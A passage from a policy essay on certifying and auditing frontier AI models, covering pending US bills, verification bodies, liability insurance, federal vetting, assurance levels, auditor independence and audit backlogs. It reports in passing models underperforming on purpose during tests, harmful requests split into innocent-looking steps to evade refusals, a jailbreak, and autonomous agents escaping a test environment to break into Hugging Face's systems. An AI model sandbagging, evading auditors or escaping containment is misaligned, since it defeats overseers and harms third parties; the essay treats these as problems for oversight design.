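Companies of any size can take part, so the pilot could help an unknown developer prove itself. The limit of five IVOs is more of a problem. If each specialises in a different risk, a developer will have only one to choose from for each risk. This would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient IVO, but it would also let each IVO charge what it liked, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one.

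California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have given developers a shield against lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general, but the bill failed. Weil argues that such a shield weakens safety, because a developer does only what the shield requires and stops looking for other worthwhile ways to reduce risk.

A shield would also be worth most to the largest companies. If verification cost $200,000 a year, a developer expecting $50 million in annual claims would save far more than it spent, while one expecting $50,000 would lose money. The small developer might still want protection from a single ruinous lawsuit, but insurance could also provide that. Of these proposals, SB 813 comes closest to what critics of certification fear.

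Virginia has only told a state commission to study the IVO model.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, takes a looser approach. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have to wait for licences, so more could enter the market, which would help smaller developers find one at a reasonable price. But regulators could not discipline an evaluator by revoking its licence, so its honesty would depend on concern for its reputation, which did little to keep TRUSTe's website seals reliable. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

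### Federal vetting without a licensing law

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration began vetting models without new legislation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most advanced models for up to 30 days, mainly for cyber capabilities, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. According to the legal journal Just Security, the president could not have imposed licensing by order without a law authorizing it.

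On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the action was apparently prompted by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or threshold.

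The legal basis was also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department might have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category for model weights.

Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI complied but did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

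In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The order disclaims any power to license, but the government had made one leading developer withdraw its models and another limit a release. The Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

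The first companies to suffer were two of the largest, which suggests the system was not designed to protect them. Thirty days is also short compared with the years that FedRAMP or the Orange Book took. The danger to newcomers comes from the secrecy. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A developer that cannot see the rules cannot prepare for them unless it is in regular contact with officials and can ask. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

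A system that depends on officials' discretion may favour companies for their political connections more than for their size. Transformer could not tell whether the action against Anthropic came from concern about safety or from the administration's dislike of the company. Staged releases also favour some customers, because organisations on the approved list get the new model weeks before their competitors.

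The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of vetting. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the Act's emergency powers. This rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to a supposedly voluntary request. But an official who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export control, could argue that the rule did not apply.

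### Insurance instead of hired auditors

Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thinks licensing cannot fix the IVO model. To identify IVOs that were too lenient, the government would need experts who could second-guess them, and if it had those experts it would not need IVOs. He proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also pays when the judgement is wrong.

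Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an incident that costs other people $2 billion. An insurer that covers the whole loss has to charge at least $20 million a year. If better security cut the chance to a quarter of 1 per cent, the premium could fall to $5 million, so the developer would gain if the improvement cost less than $15 million a year. Insurers would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose clients if they charged too much. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires expertise in AI.

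Weil's model is car insurance. American insurers pay when drivers injure somebody, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Manufacturers, rather than insurers, now pay Underwriters Laboratories, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. The victims of a cyberattack by an AI model may never have used it, so customers put less pressure on its developer.

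The most serious objection is that insurance stops working for the worst disasters. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital and a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer cannot lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. The premium would reflect half of 1 per cent of the risk. Weil accepts this limit and would add public oversight for extreme risks, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and have courts award punitive damages for near misses. He also suggests sharing the cost of a catastrophe among all frontier developers, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. He thinks precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment, would also reduce the extreme risks.

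Insurers also lack data. LawAI's own blog describes how cyber insurers struggled to price policies because companies kept attacks quiet. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers are pulling back from AI risks. It proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data, a federal backstop for the largest losses, and licensed IVOs. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any history of losses, and charged more when they were unsure.

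That extra charge could itself protect incumbents. A developer with ten years of records would look safer to an insurer than a newcomer with none, even if the newcomer's model was less dangerous. Weil argues that a developer that cannot afford its premium should slow down, which is reasonable if the premium reflects danger but less so if it reflects a lack of records. A minimum amount of cover that rose with computing power would be fairer than a flat one. Sharing the cost of a catastrophe would raise the same problem. If ten developers split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion, which a large company might survive but a start-up would not.

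### Where the bills stand

LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The June draft was only a discussion text.

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, so it could survive the change of majority, but any new version would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Weil thinks an amendment would be enough to add compulsory insurance, and he expects proposals like SB 813 to return.

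Connecticut's pilot is the only one of these IVO schemes already in law, so it will probably produce the first evidence of how IVOs behave. The state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it opens, and courts may not have tested any verification by then.

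## Design choices for AI conformance schemes

Many recent American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, leave the details of an AI scheme to officials. Those officials could draw on four decades of security certification, but a frontier AI model is harder to certify than an encryption module.

### How AI differs from an encryption module

A FIPS 140 certificate covers one version of a module for up to five years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, Opus 4.5 in late November and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. At that pace, it would release about five more models in the 348 days that a FIPS validation then took on average. Safeguards change even faster, because a developer can adjust a filter or give a model a new tool without retraining it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

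Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are also less settled than tests for encryption, where testers can check an algorithm's outputs against NIST's correct answers for sample inputs. No such answers exist for whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. Testers have to try to elicit the ability, and if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

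A model's abilities depend on how people run it, unlike an encryption module, which does the same calculation in a bank as in a phone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A model may also refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when a program splits it into innocent-looking steps. The difference from encryption modules is one of degree, since a series of permitted requests could also extract the keys from IBM's certified 4758 card.

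Very few firms build frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the US number at five to ten, while the November 2026 FIPS list included 70 vendors. An auditor with so few possible clients can hardly afford to lose one, and researchers have too few firms for most statistical comparisons.

### Time, access and cost so far

Outside assessors have usually had days or weeks to test a new model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and assessors have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. In the table, METR is a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

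| Model | Release | Assessor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

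Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of these models, only GPT-5 could have met that standard. METR first got access to it four weeks before its release, but it is unclear whether that access lasted until the release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time.

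Assessors have also had limited access to the models. By the end of 2025 most could only send prompts and read the replies. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" to decide whether the results of its own evaluation of GPT-5 were misleading, according to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

Even a serious incident did not give outsiders much more access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

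The most complete proposal for a better scheme is the scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research group AVERI. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the same kind of interface customers use, and some internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
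| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, decision records, staff in several departments | Systems they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

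The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

Like the Common Criteria's assurance levels, an AAL measures how thorough an audit was. An audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily mistake a high level for a good result, so a scheme should always publish the auditor's conclusion next to the level.

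### Who is covered

A scheme can cover certain uses of AI, as the EU's high-risk rules do. It can also cover models above a threshold of training computation, or companies above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for covering companies, an approach they call entity-based regulation.

Their case against computing thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which improved mainly by reasoning for longer before they answered. The small o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations specified in California's SB 1047. Training computation is also hard to define. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or let a model go on learning after release. The law would have to specify whether each of these counts, and developers could then plan their training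 to stay just under the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would have a worse effect, because developers could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

Some risks also do not come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year.

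Such a threshold is better for small developers than a discount, because they owe nothing until they reach it. For a developer spending $1 billion, even a $600,000 audit would add only 0.06 per cent to its spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They argue that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models from firms far below the threshold, although they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

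Other writers disagree about which measure to use:

- In 2024, before their paper appeared, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended computing thresholds as the lightest burden on start-ups. It argued that spending and user numbers are less closely related to a model's performance.
- a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* prefers revenue, because computing and cost thresholds can catch small firms. The venture capital firm invests in such companies. A revenue test on its own would miss a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which puts little emphasis on releasing products.
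- Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that small models can cause harm in sensitive settings. Their target is computing thresholds, but the point applies equally to spending.
- The Center for Data Innovation wants the Commerce Department to maintain a definition based on capabilities. This would track the danger more closely, but it would bring back the incentive not to look.

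Under the FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, officials would have to review the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending at least every two years but could only raise them. If cheap models became dangerous, the scheme could not cover them without a new law. Officials should be able to lower the thresholds as well as raise them, and smaller developers should be able to volunteer for the same certificate as their larger rivals.

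### Model version, safeguard or company

A certificate for one model version is easy to understand but soon out of date. It can also discourage improvement, as when OpenSSL's developers left a known bug in their certified module.

A version can also be safe when the company is not. A developer may guard its public chatbot well but let its own staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions, or leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly secured server. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls these mistakes "abstraction errors" and recommends auditing the whole company. The 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud exposed a similar gap.

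A company certificate stays valid when the company updates its models, but good procedures can still produce a dangerous model. The certificate should therefore depend partly on tests of the company's safeguards and riskiest models.

Which audit is cheaper depends on how often a developer releases models. Six AAL-1 audits a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, while a company-wide AAL-2 audit would cost a little over $1 million. A start-up with one model would pay less for a single AAL-1 audit. Buyers would also learn nearly as much about the start-up from that audit as from a company-wide one, because the start-up has little else to examine.

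Certifying safeguards separately could help newcomers further. A small developer could buy a tested filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, much as software firms buy a validated encryption module. The main objection is that combining safe parts does not reliably produce a safe system. A filter that catches dangerous answers from one model may miss them from another that phrases them differently, so each combination would need at least a short test. A popular filter would also spread its flaws to every product that used it, as Infineon's library did.

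### Updates

A conformance scheme could require a new audit after every change, but then the audit would always lag behind the product. It could instead let developers notify the regulator of changes, as cloud providers can under FedRAMP 20x, or it could approve planned changes in advance, as the EU's AI Act allows.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes conditional certificates. Each would list the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or carry a warning until somebody had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine the slow-changing parts of a company, such as its management, once or twice a year, and review training runs and releases as they happened. Software would monitor the model's behaviour for changes.

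There is no agreement yet on what counts as a significant change. The FRONTIER Act gives examples of a "substantial modification", including releasing a model's weights and adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but leaves the exact criteria to officials. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid defining what counts as a new model. Developers would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they had found, and between reports they would disclose any decision likely to make their systems much more capable or more dangerous.

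Certificates could treat safety fixes and new abilities differently. A developer that tightens a filter after users find a way round it should be able to ship the fix at once and report it afterwards. A developer that lets its model send email from users' accounts should need a review before the certificate covers the new feature. Some changes will both fix a safety problem and add an ability, and developers will be tempted to describe a new ability as a safety fix. Auditors can partly check for this by sending the same prompts to the public service every day and looking for unexplained changes in the answers.

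### Who picks and pays the auditor

The simplest arrangement lets the developer choose and pay its own auditors and assessors, as the FRONTIER Act does for both the yearly auditor and the licensed assessor. The Gujarat experiment showed that outcomes can change when auditors no longer depend on the firms they inspect. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, is a warning against relying on developers' own checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from managers.

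The small number of developers makes auditors' independence harder to protect. Rules in other industries treat an auditor as too dependent when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. If eight developers paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven of them as clients to stay below 15 per cent, so only one auditor could comply. If three auditors split the developers as evenly as possible, each would get at least a third of its fees from one client. Auditors would need plenty of work outside frontier AI, or the limit would have to be higher.

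Under a levy, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. A charge of 0.1 per cent on eight developers that each spend $1 billion a year would raise $8 million, enough for eight AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimate. The licensing office would choose an auditor with the right skills for each developer. Insurers could pay the auditors instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026 but did not recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

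Developers will reasonably object that they would have to show their most valuable secrets to an auditor they did not choose, who might audit a competitor the next month. Companies negotiating a merger handle this problem by having a separate team read confidential files in a closed room. A scheme could use similar rooms and let developers reject an auditor who has a conflict of interest.

Changing who pays would not be enough if developers still controlled access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for leading developers, presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate". A scheme would therefore have to set the minimum access that assessors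 receive.

A 2026 proposal on Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation with every frontier developer as a member. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Such a body could collect the levy and assign the auditors. But the largest members could dominate it and write rules that suit themselves, so it would need a board made up mostly of outsiders.

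### When the queue grows too long

Suppose a scheme covers eight developers that each release six models a year. A team of five audits each release for 20 business days, the EU's suggested minimum. Once a year, ten people also spend 60 business days examining each company. After holidays, training and research, an auditor has 160 days a year for audits.

| Work | Audits a year | Person-days each | Total person-days | Auditors needed |
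|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 48 | 100 | 4,800 | 30 |
| Whole companies | 8 | 600 | 4,800 | 30 |
| Total | 56 | | 9,600 | 60 |

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that METR has 21 to 50 staff, that Apollo Research has 15 to 20, and that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Recruiting sixty auditors is therefore realistic, but the scheme would have to take many of them away from other work.

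Suppose developers start releasing twice as many models. The 30 release auditors can still finish only four audits a month, but eight requests arrive, so the backlog grows by four a month.

| Months after demand doubles | Releases waiting | Wait before a new audit starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 months |
| 6 | 24 | 6 months |
| 12 | 48 | 12 months |

After six months, a developer that submitted a model would release about six newer ones before the auditors reached it. Hiring would help slowly, because new auditors need training, as reviewers did in the US Common Criteria scheme. If the office doubled its release auditors at once and the new ones became productive after a year, the backlog would stop growing at 48 models, but the wait would remain six months as long as demand stayed high. Clearing the backlog within another year would take 90 release auditors instead of the original 30.

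A six-month wait for certification would matter most if developers needed a certificate before release. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year would spend $500 million during the wait, more than 800 times the highest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

An office under pressure will be tempted to shorten its audits instead. Cutting each audit from 20 business days to ten would immediately remove the cause of the backlog. But auditors would then have about two weeks, as METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and without a published rule, outsiders might not notice that the certificate now provided less assurance.

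It would be better to set a limit on waiting times in advance. For example, if an audit has not begun within 60 days, the developer could get an interim certificate after a short check, as FIPS 140 vendors did in 2024. The public list would label the certificate as interim, and it would last until the full audit so that nobody had to pay for the process twice. A dangerous model could get a certificate because the auditors were busy, so the office should refuse one if the short check finds a serious problem or a major new ability.

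A developer could also fill the queue with releases to make interim certificates more common. Limiting each developer to one queued release at a time would prevent this and protect newcomers, because a ninth developer would have at most eight releases ahead of it, or two months' work for the auditors. Large developers would have to decide which of their models most needed an audit.

### What is published

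A scheme can publish only its certificates, a summary of each audit, or the full report with sensitive parts removed. Secrecy protected the makers of insecure card terminals, while published security policies exposed the fixed keys in FIPS 140 modules.

Developers still have a lot of control over what assessors publish. METR wrote its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the findings.

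*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. METR has already done something similar. It read a developer's unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

The summary should also cover failures, which Common Criteria vendors could keep private. An AI scheme could list every audit when it starts and record how it ended, including audits the developer abandoned. Each entry would name the auditor and the version audited, and give the length of the audit in days, the kind of access the auditor had, any request the developer refused and the number of serious problems the auditor found.

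The main drawback of publishing audit results is that some details could help attackers. A test of whether a model knows how to make a pathogen may contain dangerous information, and developers would train their models to pass any test they could read. Publishing only counts and conclusions avoids most of these problems. Developers may also be reluctant to volunteer if a failed audit becomes news, so a voluntary scheme might briefly delay publication while the developer fixes the problem.

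### Measuring the effect on safety

Security certification has run for four decades without a good comparison of certified and uncertified products. An AI scheme should plan one before it starts, but serious incidents are too rare to use as the measure. If each of eight developers had a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, one would happen about every 12 years on average. If a scheme halved the risk, one would happen about every 25 years, and nobody could tell from a decade of records whether the scheme had worked.

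Testing the auditors would give results sooner. Goyal and colleagues show how, by setting audit tasks with known answers. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. They used three tasks:

- To measure bias, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers had trained 1,650 small models with known gaps. More questions and more computing power helped more than deeper access.
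- To detect tampering, the auditor had to recognise when a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different question. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive.
- To detect lies, the auditor judged replies from four large language models. A little internal access made most of the difference. When the lies were of a new kind, extra access did not always help, but extra computing power did.

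A regulator could therefore accept more testing in place of deeper access when a company's hiring model is in question, but not when it suspects the company of cheating. The first two results come from very small models, so the trade-off between testing and access may differ for frontier systems. Goyal and colleagues note that better methods might get more from the same resources.

Human auditors can take the same kind of test. In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the model's weights and training data found a hidden goal that researchers had planted, while a team that could only query the model did not. A licensing office could give every auditor a model with planted flaws once a year and publish how many each one found. It could also vary the time allowed to measure how many more flaws auditors miss in shorter audits. They might, for example, find 90 per cent in 20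 days but only half in ten.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and auditors could learn to look for the kinds the office tends to plant. A second team should therefore repeat a random sample of real audits, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. This would be expensive, since repeating one release audit in ten would take about 480 person-days a year in the example above, or the work of three auditors.

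### How two schemes compare

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is already in use, whereas the AALs are mostly a plan. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects problems. An accredited private body audits these procedures, checks them every year and renews the certificate every three years.

| Choice | AALs | ISO/IEC 42001 |
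|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose AI within a year of the state of the art | Any organisation that applies |
| What the certificate covers | One system at AAL-1, increasingly the whole company above that | Management procedures, within a scope the applicant defines |
| Updates | Certificate lapses after a significant change | Yearly checks |
| Who picks and pays | Undecided | The applicant |
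| Long queues | Regular public reports on capacity, but no limit on waiting | No rule |
| Publication | Public summary with the conclusions | The certificate, but no findings |
| Effect on safety | Repeat audits and comparisons between auditors | The organisation's own reviews |

The AALs handle updates and scope much better than security certification did. They are weakest on the queue and the choice of auditor, which have caused the most trouble in earlier schemes. They also depend on access that developers have so far rarely granted.

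ISO/IEC 42001 is easier for newcomers because it is open to firms of any size and does not require a new certificate for every release. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model, since the standard sets no maximum level of risk for a model. The certificate would be most useful as a first step, like the SOC 2 report that lets a small cloud provider into FedRAMP. A start-up could use it to win its first cautious customers, but a frontier developer would still need auditors to test its models.
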